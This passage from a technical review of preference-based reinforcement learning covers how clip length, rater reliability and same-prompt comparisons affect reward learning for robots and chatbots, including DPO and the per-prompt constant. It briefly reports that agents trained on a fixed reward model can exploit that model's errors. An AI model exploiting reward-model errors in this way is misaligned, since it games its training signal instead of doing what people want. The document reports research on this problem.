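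The advantage of whole segments also depends on the recordings. The recordings came from four policies of different skill, so a segment was usually good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better if good and bad actions alternate at random. A robot that walks well for 50 steps and then trips would be a hard case for PAWS, because PAWS gives the stumble the same weight as the good steps before it.

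### A formula for the best length

Assmus and colleagues derive an explicit trade-off as part of SP3O, their method for training a policy without a reward model. In each round, the program cuts runs from the current policy into clips of $L$ steps and pairs the clips at random. It collects many answers about each pair (50 in the robot experiments). If 40 of the 50 favour the left clip, the program inverts the Bradley-Terry formula to get a difference of $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4, between the clips. It then makes the actions in the better clip more likely and those in the worse clip less likely, by an amount that depends on this difference.

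The policy changes several times before the next round of answers. To keep using the old clips, the program reweights each one by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the same actions. This weight is the product of one factor per step. If each factor is 1.02, the weight is 1.10 after 5 steps but 2.21 after 40, so even a small change in the policy can distort the weight of a long clip. SP3O limits the size of each factor to reduce this problem.

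The formula for length addresses the simpler question of how accurately the program can estimate a policy's value from segments. In the preference model, the rater's answer includes a forecast of the rewards the policy will earn from the segment's last step onward. The model discounts later rewards by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, so if every reward is between 0 and 1, no total can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

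Suppose raters watch $N$ steps in a round, which is enough for $N/2L$ pairs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of $n$ independent numbers is likely to stray from its true value. For numbers between 0 and $B$, the error is at most $B\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/2n}$ with probability $1-\delta$. Setting $B = 1/(1-\gamma)$ and $n = N/2L$, and adding the rater's error about the future, gives

$$\text{error} \;\le\; B\,\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}\,\log\frac{2}{\delta}} \;+\; \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}.$$

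The square-root term is the sampling error. It grows with $L$ because raters can watch fewer clips within the same viewing budget when each clip is longer. In the other term, $\nu$ is the largest error a rater can make in the forecast. The forecast starts at the end of the clip, so a longer clip pushes the forecast further into the future, where it has less weight.

For example, let $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\nu = 5$, so a forecast can be wrong by half the largest possible total. The table shows the limit on the error for two viewing budgets.

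| Steps in each clip | $N = 10{,}000$ | $N = 100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.19 | 5.06 |
| 10 | 2.54 | 2.13 |
| 20 | 1.53 | 0.95 |
| 34 | **1.27** | 0.51 |
| 46 | 1.35 | **0.46** |
| 100 | 1.92 | 0.61 |

The best length is 34 steps for the smaller budget and 46 for the larger one. The larger budget provides more clips to average over, so sampling error matters less and reducing the effect of bad forecasts, which longer clips do, matters more. But ten times as much viewing adds only 12 steps to the best length. The exact choice isn't critical, since any length from 25 to 45 steps gives a limit within 7 per cent of the lowest for the smaller budget.

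The formula assumes that viewing time is proportional to length, which was not true of the shortest clips in 2017. But if each clip takes as much extra time as watching 15 more steps, the best length for the smaller budget rises only from 34 to 36.

The forecast error matters far more. Assmus and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 on most tasks in their robot experiments, and 45 pairs of full 1,000-step runs contain 90,000 steps. With these numbers, the best length is a single step if forecasts are wrong by at most 5, and about 335 steps if they can be wrong by as much as 50. Nobody knows how large the error is for real raters, so experimenters can't yet use the formula to choose a length.

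The formula also assumes that raters discount within the clip. With a discount of 0.9, the last step of a 34-step clip counts only 3 per cent as much as the first. Knox and colleagues point out that people don't typically discount the future by a constant factor, and it is hard to imagine anyone doing so within a second or two of video. If raters give the end of the clip full weight, their forecast error doesn't shrink with length, and the shortest clips come out best under the formula. A longer clip might still improve the forecast by showing more of how the agent behaves, but the formula leaves this out because it treats $\nu$ as fixed.

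### Testing the formula on robots

Assmus and colleagues tested the trade-off on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. They tried clip lengths from 5 to 40 steps with six viewing budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest, and averaged the results over 4,000 random seeds. The best length rose steadily with the budget, as the formula predicts.

The raters were simulated, and they used the rewards the agent went on to earn in that run as their forecast, so errors in the forecast came from chance and not from misunderstanding the robot. With a discount of 0.99, the forecast kept 68 per cent of its weight even in the longest clips. The test supports the general pattern, but it doesn't measure how quickly a person's mistakes about the future lose influence as clips get longer.

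Assmus and colleagues also compared SP3O, using clips of 5, 20 or 50 steps, with three methods that compare whole runs. On each of the three robots, SP3O outperformed the other methods at the longest run length with at least one of its clip lengths. All but one of the methods showed the rater the same total number of steps, but SP3O received many more answers because its clips were shorter. With 20-step clips, 90,000 steps make 2,250 pairs, compared with 45 pairs of whole runs. At 50 answers per pair and 100 rounds, one training run uses more than 11 million answers, compared with 700 on the robot tasks of 2017. They acknowledge that the method suits only situations where feedback is easy to get.

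### Why recent tests disagree

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, found that clip length had little overall effect, although they had expected longer clips to help by providing more context. Their method first learns a compact description of each state from recorded runs, without using rewards or preferences. It then describes a clip by averaging the descriptions of its states, and uses the comparisons to find which direction in this space of descriptions people prefer.

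The average score across four simulated walker tasks was 763 with 200-step clips, 809 with 100, 770 with 50 and 776 with 25. Yang and colleagues suggest that walking is so repetitive that a short clip already shows what matters. Scores on some individual tasks changed more. When the clips shrank from 200 to 25 steps, the score fell from 962 to 874 on the walking task and rose from 606 to 758 on the flipping task. The 200-step results come from five runs and the others from three, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

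Their main experiments allow a broader but less controlled comparison. A simulated rater answered 2,000 questions about 200-step clips in one set-up and 2,000 about 25-step clips, all drawn from the same pool of 400, in the other. Averaged over 16 tasks, the shorter clips gave a score only about 5 per cent lower and required an eighth of the viewing. The loss was larger in a maze where a moving point has to reach a goal. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the short clips, many of which show movement with no clear direction. But some parts of the maze also rarely appeared in the recordings, so clip length may not be the main cause.

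Much of the disagreement between these tests disappears once it is clear what each one changed and what it held equal.

| Test | What varied | What stayed equal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Clips or single frames | Number of answers | Single frames much worse |
| Assmus and colleagues | Clips of 5 to 40 steps | Steps watched | Best length grew with the budget |
| Yang and colleagues, walker | Clips of 25 to 200 steps | Probably the number of answers | Little difference on average |
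| Taranovic and colleagues, comparisons | Segments of one step or more | Steps in the comparisons | Longer segments hurt single-step updates |
| Taranovic and colleagues, updates | Pieces of 8 to 64 steps | The answers themselves | Shorter pieces worse |

The effect of length also depends on the method. Yang and colleagues average over a clip, which removes much of the effect. They also scale the preference model so that a longer clip doesn't automatically produce a more certain answer, which avoids the flattening that Du and colleagues describe. PAWS and SP3O add up numbers over a segment, and SP3O also multiplies probabilities over it, so length affects them more directly.

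Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the rest, since a few steps can represent a steady walk better than a route through a maze. But they can't explain all of it, because clip length still affected the results of Assmus and colleagues on HalfCheetah, a repetitive running task.

All these tests used simulated raters, so the absence of human raters doesn't explain why their results disagree. It does limit what can be concluded from them about practice. Unlike a person, a simulated rater has no more trouble understanding a 5-step clip than a 200-step one, and it doesn't lose attention during the longer one. The tests therefore show what the program can learn from answers of a given quality, but not how clip length affects that quality.

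### Lengths used with people

People have mostly watched clips of one or two seconds, and the researchers have usually fixed the length in advance.

| Work | Length of each clip | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | 1.5 seconds, 15 to 60 steps | Mostly contractors |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 1.7 seconds, 25 steps | Contractors |
| *S-EPOA* (2024) | 1.5 seconds, 50 steps | The authors |
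| *STAIR* (2025) | About 1 second (20 steps) or 2 seconds (50 steps) | The authors |
| *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), Hopper | Up to 200 steps | Study participants |

*STAIR* used clips of two lengths, but it didn't test the effect of length because raters answered a different question about each. They watched one-second clips to decide which agent did better, and two-second clips to decide whether both agents had reached the same stage of the task. Taranovic and colleagues collected 50 comparisons per task from each of ten people outside their team, but they didn't vary clip length.

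The Hopper study found 50 steps too short to judge the robot's behaviour properly, and avoided much longer clips because they tend to make reward learning harder. Participants rated clips one at a time instead of comparing them. Some clips ended early because the robot had failed, so the longer ones typically showed better behaviour. A participant could therefore have rated clips fairly well by their length alone, which isn't possible when all clips are equally long.

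The informal remarks from 2017 still seem to be the only direct evidence of how clip length affects human answers. A proper test would give the same people clips of several lengths and compare the resulting policies after equal rating time, because matching the number of answers would favour long clips and matching the number of frames would favour short ones. It would also record how often people choose "can't tell", since a clip too short to follow may produce no usable answer.

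## How reliable the raters are

Researchers check raters by measuring how often they agree with one another, how often their answers match the reward that defines the task, and how well an agent performs after training on those answers. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. The contractors who rated the Ant robot in 2017 put an upright posture first, which departed from the task's reward, but the robot learned better as a result. And if every rater prefers the robot with the straightest back, they agree perfectly, but the robot may learn to stand stiffly when it should walk.

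Outside benchmark tasks, researchers usually have no reward function to check raters' answers against, which is why they ask people. They can instead use agreement between raters, which is easy to measure, and the agent's behaviour, which they can judge only after training.

### Allowing for mistakes

The Bradley-Terry model expects almost no errors on clear pairs, but people's chance of a slip stays the same however large the difference is. That is why Christiano and colleagues treated one answer in ten as random, which changes the formula to

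$$\hat P = 0.9\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} + 0.05 .$$

The resulting 95 per cent cap on certainty reduces the effect of unexpected answers on the reward model. Suppose a rater picks the clip that the reward model puts 10 points behind. Under the plain formula, this answer adds 10 to the loss and pushes the rewards with nearly full force. With the allowance for slips, it adds 3, and the push is less than a thousandth as strong. On a closer pair, with a difference of 2, the push falls only from 0.88 to 0.60. Most slips on clear pairs therefore have little effect, while unexpected answers on close pairs still change the rewards. The drawback is that a rater's correction also has little effect when the reward model is confidently wrong.

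*B-Pref* provides simulated raters with one flaw each, so that researchers can test which flaws a method tolerates. For a clip of $H$ steps, the probability of preferring clip 1 is

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}(r^1_t-r^2_t)\big)} .$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the rater picks the clip with more reward. At $\beta = 0$ the rater chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the error rate approaches zero. A $\gamma$ below 1 gives more weight to the end of the clip, as if the rater remembered it better than the beginning.

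| Simulated rater | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with more reward |
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley-Terry model, so errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistaken | Picks the wrong clip one time in ten, however clear the pair |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Tie-giving | Calls a tie if the two totals are close |

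In a 25-step clip, the short-sighted rater gives the first step 8 per cent of the weight of the last. The mistaken rater gives wrong answers as often as the 2017 formula assumes random ones. Since half of random answers are correct by chance, this rater errs twice as often as the formula allows for.

The two methods tested, PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method, did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tie-giving raters, but often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken ones. On a four-legged robot, the skipping and tie-giving raters led to better results than the perfect one, probably because a perfect rater always names a winner, even between two nearly equal clips, without indicating how small the margin was.

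All six raters look only at the reward inside the clips, so none of them adjusts for where a clip starts. Collecting more answers partly cancels out random mistakes, but not an error that all the raters share. For example, if every rater gives a robot too much credit for starting on its feet, ten times as many answers will reinforce that error in the program.

### What a human answer is worth

Counting information gives a rough scale for error rates. If an answer to an evenly balanced question is wrong at random with probability $p$, it carries

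$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is one bit for a rater who never errs and nothing for one who guesses. At an error rate of 11 per cent, it is half a bit.

Human answers on the 2017 robot tasks were at least half as useful as simulated ones. At worst, they were as useful as answers from a rater who makes a random error about one time in nine. But people also look for different things than a simulated rater does, and this error rate doesn't capture that difference.

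### Fifty people for every pair

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) made a more detailed comparison in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated two-legged robot, Walker, to stand, walk and run. In each of ten rounds, 20,000 training steps apart, the program picked 200 pairs of clips for each task, and fifty people judged every pair. Altogether, 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

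The majority answer became the label for each pair. The researchers discarded pairs that most people could not judge and used 100 of the remaining labels per round, or 1,000 per task. The last round came at step 190,000, and training then continued to step 500,000 without new answers. Other agents learned from a perfect simulated rater.

The table gives the task reward each agent earned as a fraction of what an agent trained on the true reward earned over the same steps. The first two rows come from a separate test in which the agents trained for 20,000 steps after one round of answers.

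| Stage | Answers from | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Simulated rater | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Simulated rater | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Simulated rater | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The first round is the cleanest comparison, because people and the simulated rater judged the same clips. The robot had only been exploring, and human answers gave better results on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties. People declared a tie when neither clip looked better, while the simulated rater never did in that round. This fits the *B-Pref* result for the four-legged robot. The score of 1.01 on running is weak evidence, though, because an agent trained on the true reward has probably barely begun to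 run by that stage and is easy to match.

Over the ten rounds, human and simulated answers worked about equally well. A gap appeared after the last round and was largest on standing, where agents taught by people stayed at about 0.6 and those taught by the simulated rater reached 0.96. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people are less able than the simulated rater to guide a robot whose behaviour is already close to the target, and that the rewards learned from people's answers generalised less well to such behaviour.

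The timing suggests that the lack of new questions also contributed. The agents trained on a fixed reward model for the last 310,000 steps, and Ibarz and colleagues had found that agents can exploit the errors in such a model. The model trained on simulated answers was also fixed but held up much better, so it presumably had fewer errors to exploit. More answers at that stage might have corrected some errors in the model trained on human answers, but the study did not test this.

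Independent mistakes are an unlikely cause, because the majority vote removes most of them. If each person were right only 60 per cent of the time and erred independently, the majority of fifty would be right about nine times in ten. The vote would not remove errors that people share, or any difference between what people consider good standing and what the task rewards.

The scoring favours the simulated rater here because its answers come from the same reward used to measure the result. A human viewer might score the robots differently. For example, the agent that people taught to "walk" was running, with both feet leaving the ground.

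### Agreement without better policies

To measure agreement among the fifty people, Metcalf and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is how often two raters give the same answer and $P_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. Suppose there were only two possible answers, both equally common, so that chance alone produced 50 per cent agreement. A kappa of 0.1 would then mean that two raters agree 55 per cent of the time, and a kappa of 0.45 that they agree about 72 per cent of the time.

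Across the three tasks, kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Agents trained on human answers did better than those trained on simulated answers when raters agreed least, but fell behind after raters had come to agree much more. This doesn't mean that agreement is harmful, because the clips also changed, from random thrashing to attempts at the task, in which one robot was more often plainly better. Kappa depends on the clips as well as on the people judging them.

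Raters can agree with one another without agreeing with the simulated rater. Late in training, people agreed with one another more on standing than on walking or running. But over the ten rounds, their majority answers matched the simulated rater least often on standing, and the resulting policy fell furthest behind. People may have shared an idea of good standing that differed from the reward, but Metcalf and colleagues did not test this explanation.

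Disagreement with the reward does not reliably show that raters' answers are bad. In the first round, the majority answer matched the simulated rater's on 71 per cent of pairs for standing, 75 per cent for walking and 58 per cent for running. If the mismatches on the other 42 per cent of running pairs were random errors, each answer would carry about a fiftieth of a bit of information, yet the agents did slightly better with these answers than with simulated ones. Some mismatches were ties, which the simulated rater never called but which may have been sensible answers to pairs with no clear winner.

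Metcalf and colleagues also tested whether to train only on pairs with high agreement. They took 100 pairs from the first round: those with the most agreement, those with the least, or a random selection.

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Low-agreement pairs were worst on every task, as expected. High-agreement pairs were worse than random ones for standing and walking, and their small advantage for running was within the normal variation between runs. The differences would probably have been larger with more pairs, since only 173 usable pairs remained and 27 of them were in both the highest and the lowest group. One plausible reason high-agreement pairs didn't help more is that they tend to show the same few obvious contrasts, so the reward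 model learns little from additional ones.

### The most informative pairs can be the hardest to judge

Choosing pairs on which the reward models disagree makes the raters' job harder, because the two clips are often similar. A rater who sees no difference between them may skip the question or guess.

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, measured the problem with a simulated rater that skipped a pair if the two clips' total rewards differed by less than half the average clip's total reward. On four robot tasks, the rater answered only 13 to 32 per cent of the pairs that the program chose by disagreement, compared with 36 to 50 per cent for a standard reward model without this selection rule.

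Even so, the method that chose by disagreement produced better policies on all four tasks. *B-Pref* found the same on its four-legged robot, where choosing uncertain pairs led to more ties but also to higher returns. The comparison by Mu and colleagues can't show that choosing by disagreement caused the improvement, because the two methods also differ in other ways. But both results suggest that a few answers to hard questions can be more useful for training than many answers to easy ones, at least if the answers are correct.

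People may guess when two clips are close in reward, unlike simulated raters that skip such pairs. Mu and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of clips with large, medium and small differences in reward. As the differences shrank, people skipped more pairs and their answers matched the reward less often.

CLARIFY is a method for choosing pairs of clips that are both informative and clear to raters. It learns to represent each clip as a point, placing two clips far apart if raters could tell which was better and close together if they could not. It then favours pairs whose distance is typical of clear comparisons, and among those it picks the ones for which its reward models' predictions differ most.

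In a test on Walker, people gave 100 answers per run, with three runs per method.

| Method | Pairs people could judge | Answers that matched the reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only | 53.3% | 66.7% | 266 |
| CLARIFY | 63.3% | 87.1% | 421 |

If the errors were random, an answer that is right 87 per cent of the time would carry about five times as much information as one that is right 67 per cent of the time. There were only three runs, but the results are evidence from human raters that clearer questions can lead to better policies. But when Mu and colleagues chose only the pairs most likely to be clear, the success rate fell from 78 to 61 per cent at turning a dial and from 68 to 49 per cent at sweeping an object into a hole. They think the drop occurred because the selected pairs were too alike.

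When clips start in different states, a program that searches for clear pairs may select pairs with low comparability, such as a running robot next to one on its back. Mu and colleagues did not examine this risk. It would be safer to look for clear differences among clips that start in similar states.

### Teaching raters what to compare

Another way to make answers more useful is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to bring raters closer to a chosen preference model, either partial return or regret, without changing what they wanted the agent to achieve. They used the delivery-van game and tested three interventions:

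- They showed raters the partial return or the regret of each path. This requires the true reward, so it can only demonstrate what is possible.
- They taught raters to calculate the quantity, with worked examples and feedback on practice pairs. For regret, they taught the best total score the van could still reach, which ranks paths with the same start in the same order.
- They reworded the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" For partial return they asked which path "has better immediate outcomes", and for regret which path "reflects better decision-making".

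The table shows how often people's answers matched the quantity the researchers were aiming for.

| Intervention | People per group | Target | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
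| | | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing raters the quantity and training them in the same game each brought their answers closer to the intended target, for either target. Rewording the question had a smaller effect and clearly worked only for partial return. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, rewording did not bring answers significantly closer to the intended target.

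Training in partial return carried over to the new game, which had a spaceship and different rewards, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the reason. On a seven-point scale, people trained in regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained in partial return (2.4 against 1.2) and rated themselves less able to judge the quantity (4.6 against 6.0). Yet they agreed more with the rule they had learned (6.6 against 4.8). People without this training already gave preferences that matched regret 73 per cent of the time, so training had less room to improve them, and asking people to calculate regret may have interfered with a judgement they could make by intuition.

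Answers that conformed better to a preference model did not always produce better policies. After raters were trained in the same game, their answers came closer to partial return, but the rewards learned from those answers led to nearly optimal driving less often. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from partial returns. In the new game, training raters in regret did not bring their answers closer to regret, yet the resulting policies were nearly optimal more often. With ten people per group, some of these differences may be due to chance.

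The two paths in each pair in these experiments started from the same state, so the regret lessons left out that state's value, which cancels in the comparison. The results therefore show that people can learn to give more or less weight to where a path ends, but not that they can learn to correct for differences in starting value. For clips with different starts, raters would also have to estimate the value of each starting state, and the earlier delivery experiment suggests that they make only about half the necessary correction.

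### What raters believe about the agent

A rater who looks beyond the end of a clip has to imagine how the agent will continue. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that the rater's preference then depends on how capable the rater thinks the agent is. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, but a car that learns from this preference and steers badly may go over the edge.

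One experiment tested whether such beliefs affect people's answers. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving carefully, another watched a video of a car drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third watched neither. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of legal drives. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one along the same route.

People who had seen the video of the crash favoured the cautious drives more than people who had seen the video of the careful car. The difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.015$) but modest. If we paired one random person from each group, the crash viewer would be the more cautious one about 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

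The analysis covered 46 people per group, after the researchers excluded 113 of the 259 participants, and used only answers given with the highest confidence. It is therefore reasonable evidence that beliefs can influence answers, but weak evidence of how much they do so in ordinary rating. A strict test of agreement between raters would count the two groups' differing answers as unreliability, even though everyone may have wanted the same thing from the car.

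Dandekar and colleagues also ran a simulation to find out which belief works best. An agent had to cross a small grid with a cliff, and some of its moves were random. The simulated rater assumed a rate of random moves, which could differ from the true rate. The correct assumption gave the best policy at three of the four true rates (0, 30 and 50 per cent). At 10 per cent, assuming a perfect agent worked better, with a return of 3.1 against 1.5.

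They conclude that raters should have in mind the best policy the agent can reach through this training, which may not be perfect. They suggest telling raters about known limitations and occasionally showing them the agent's current behaviour. The 2017 procedure partly shows raters this behaviour, since its clips come from the latest runs. But watching a half-trained robot may lead raters to underestimate what it will be able to do later.

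### Helping raters notice differences

Some unreliability comes from the effort of watching. For *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people who had compared videos of a robot arm moving cans into bins. The participants had trouble deciding what mattered, could miss details, and expected to lose focus over a long session. One participant thought knocking a can over was a serious fault until he saw the robot pick up a fallen can. He then changed his priorities, so his later answers followed a different standard from his earlier ones.

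Lyu and colleagues built a labelling tool that marks important moments in each video and points out unusual features such as a collision or a long path. It starts with varied pairs to help people form their criteria, and it suggests a break when their answers become inconsistent. They compared the tool with a plain two-video screen in a study where 42 people each judged 105 pairs, plus 10 repeated ones to check consistency.

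People gave the same answer to a repeated pair 89 per cent of the time with the tool and 79 per cent without it. They took longer with the tool, averaging 1,877 seconds compared with 1,350. Mental effort and confidence did not differ significantly.

A rough calculation suggests that the extra time about cancels the gain. If people choose between two answers and err at random with probability $p$, they repeat an answer with probability $(1-p)^2 + p^2$. The two consistency figures then correspond to error rates of about 6 per cent with the tool and 12 per cent without it, so each answer carries 0.68 bits of information with the tool and 0.47 without. That is 43 per cent more information per answer, but each answer takes 39 per cent longer. The tool would therefore be most useful when the number of clips is limited and raters have plenty of time.

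A rater can also be consistent but inaccurate, for example by always preferring the faster arm when the task calls for gentle handling. Lyu and colleagues did not measure the quality of a policy trained on the answers, so it is not known whether the tool leads to better robots.

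## Why chatbot training compares replies to the same prompt

Raters who help train a chatbot usually see one prompt and two or more replies to it. In the terms used for robots, the state is the conversation so far and the action is a whole reply, so all the replies start from the same state. A *same-prompt comparison* therefore avoids the problem of mismatched clips, but it gives no information about whether a reply to one prompt is better than a reply to a different prompt.

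### From clips to replies

OpenAI researchers extended the method from video to text in three papers, all co-authored by Paul Christiano. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 to continue book passages in a positive or descriptive style and to summarise articles and Reddit posts. Raters read one text, saw four possible continuations or summaries, and picked the best. The paper describes this as following the 2017 method, although raters in 2017 had compared clips from different situations. The researchers offered four options to spread the effort of reading each text over more replies.

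If $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for reply $y$ to text $x$, the probability that the rater picks reply $b$ is

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}} .$$

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. With four options that score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the rater picks the first 61 per cent of the time.

The rest of the procedure changed less. A reward model learned from the raters' choices, and a policy-gradient algorithm trained the language model on its scores. Ziegler and colleagues also penalised the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which kept the text coherent and close to what the reward model could score reliably. Collecting comparisons throughout training again helped on one harder task, summarising Reddit posts, where raters preferred the resulting model's summaries 71 per cent of the time to those of a model trained only on early comparisons.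 It made no difference on the style tasks.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed raters two summaries of the same Reddit post and trained a reward model with the ordinary two-option loss. Their model gave a single score to the finished summary, whereas the 2017 reward model had scored every step of a clip and added up the scores. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this reward model to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

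Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, so reading a prompt once let a contractor produce 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled them with pairs from other prompts. They therefore processed all the pairs from one prompt together.

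Ouyang and colleagues describe the training as a *bandit* problem, in which every action ends the episode. The model replies to a random customer prompt, and the reward model scores the reply. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) describes the raters' task in the same way, with a ranking that depends only on the current prompt.

| Work | What the rater does | Amount of data | What the scores average to |
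|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Picks the best of four outputs | 5,000 choices for style, 60,000 for summaries | 0 for the original model's outputs |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Picks the better of two summaries | About 65,000 comparisons | 0 for human-written summaries |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Ranks four to nine replies | 33,000 prompts | 0 for human-written replies |

### Restarting is free with text

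In 2017, starting two segments from the same state would have required a simulator that could return to a chosen moment, and a way to choose moments worth returning to. Neither is an obstacle with text. A program can give a language model the same prompt repeatedly and get a different reply each time, because the model picks its words partly at random. The prompts come from users, so nobody has to guess which situations matter.

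Comparing replies to the same prompt returns to the design Wilson and colleagues proposed in 2012, without the drawback that made it unattractive for robots. It also removes doubt about how much raters correct for the starting state, because a hard question affects both replies equally. The replies can still lead the conversation in different directions.

### An unknown constant for every prompt

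Take any reward function $r$ and add a number $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x).$$

The probability that a rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2 stays the same, because the added number appears in both scores:

$$\sigma\big(r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2)\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Unlimited same-prompt comparisons therefore leave one constant open for every prompt.

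Suppose one user asks for the capital of Australia, and the replies "Canberra" and "Sydney" score 3 and −1. Another user asks for a poem about rain, and a good poem scores 2 and a dull one 1. Adding 10 to both poem scores doesn't change the predicted preferences between replies to the same prompt, but the dull poem now scores far higher than the correct capital. Chess ratings have the same problem when two clubs never play each other. Adding 500 points to everyone in one club wouldn't change the predictions for games within either club.

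*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a formal proposition and warns against treating a reward model's scores as absolute measurements. The zero points in the table above do not help, because each shifts every score by the same amount, while the unknown constant can differ between prompts.

In practice one network scores all prompts, so the constants are not random. If complete and correct replies win on many prompts, the network will probably give such replies high scores on new prompts too. But the overall level of the scores for each prompt depends on how the network happens to generalise, and comparisons between replies to the same prompt cannot correct it.

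*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, makes use of this freedom. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of a high reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for that goal is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

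where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities of all replies to $x$ add up to 1. Calculating it exactly would mean going through every possible reply. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two replies to the same prompt. The remaining terms involve only the policy and the reference model, so training can fit the language model directly to the raters' choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

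Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They prove that equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences and have the same best policy under the penalty, so finding any of them is enough. DPO in effect picks the one for which $Z(x)$ equals 1 at every prompt.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, the reference model gives each half the time, and $\beta$ is 1. With rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy gives the first reply 73 per cent of the time. Rewards of 101 and 100 give the same policy. DPO's own scores for the replies are 0.38 and −0.62 in both cases, so they still differ by 1 but don't show the absolute level of the rewards.

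Comparing replies to the same prompt is still standard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes both reward modelling and DPO using a preferred and a rejected answer to one input.

### When the constant does no harm

The case for ignoring the constant rests on three premises: the user chooses the prompt, the reply does not affect later prompts, and people use the scores only to compare replies to the same prompt. If the first two hold, a policy's average score under the shifted reward is

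$$\mathbb{E}[r'(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}[f(x)].$$

The last term depends on which prompts arrive, which the chatbot doesn't influence. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. This is like the earlier case where a coin toss decides which room the agent enters.

**The user chooses the prompt.** InstructGPT's training satisfies this premise because the program draws each prompt at random from a fixed collection. Even so, the per-prompt constant can make training less stable, as Rafailov and colleagues point out. If all replies to a prompt score about 100, a policy-gradient algorithm strongly reinforces whichever reply it samples, good or bad, and these updates cancel out only over many samples. The usual remedy is to subtract an estimate of the expected score for each prompt, but that estimate can be hard to learn.

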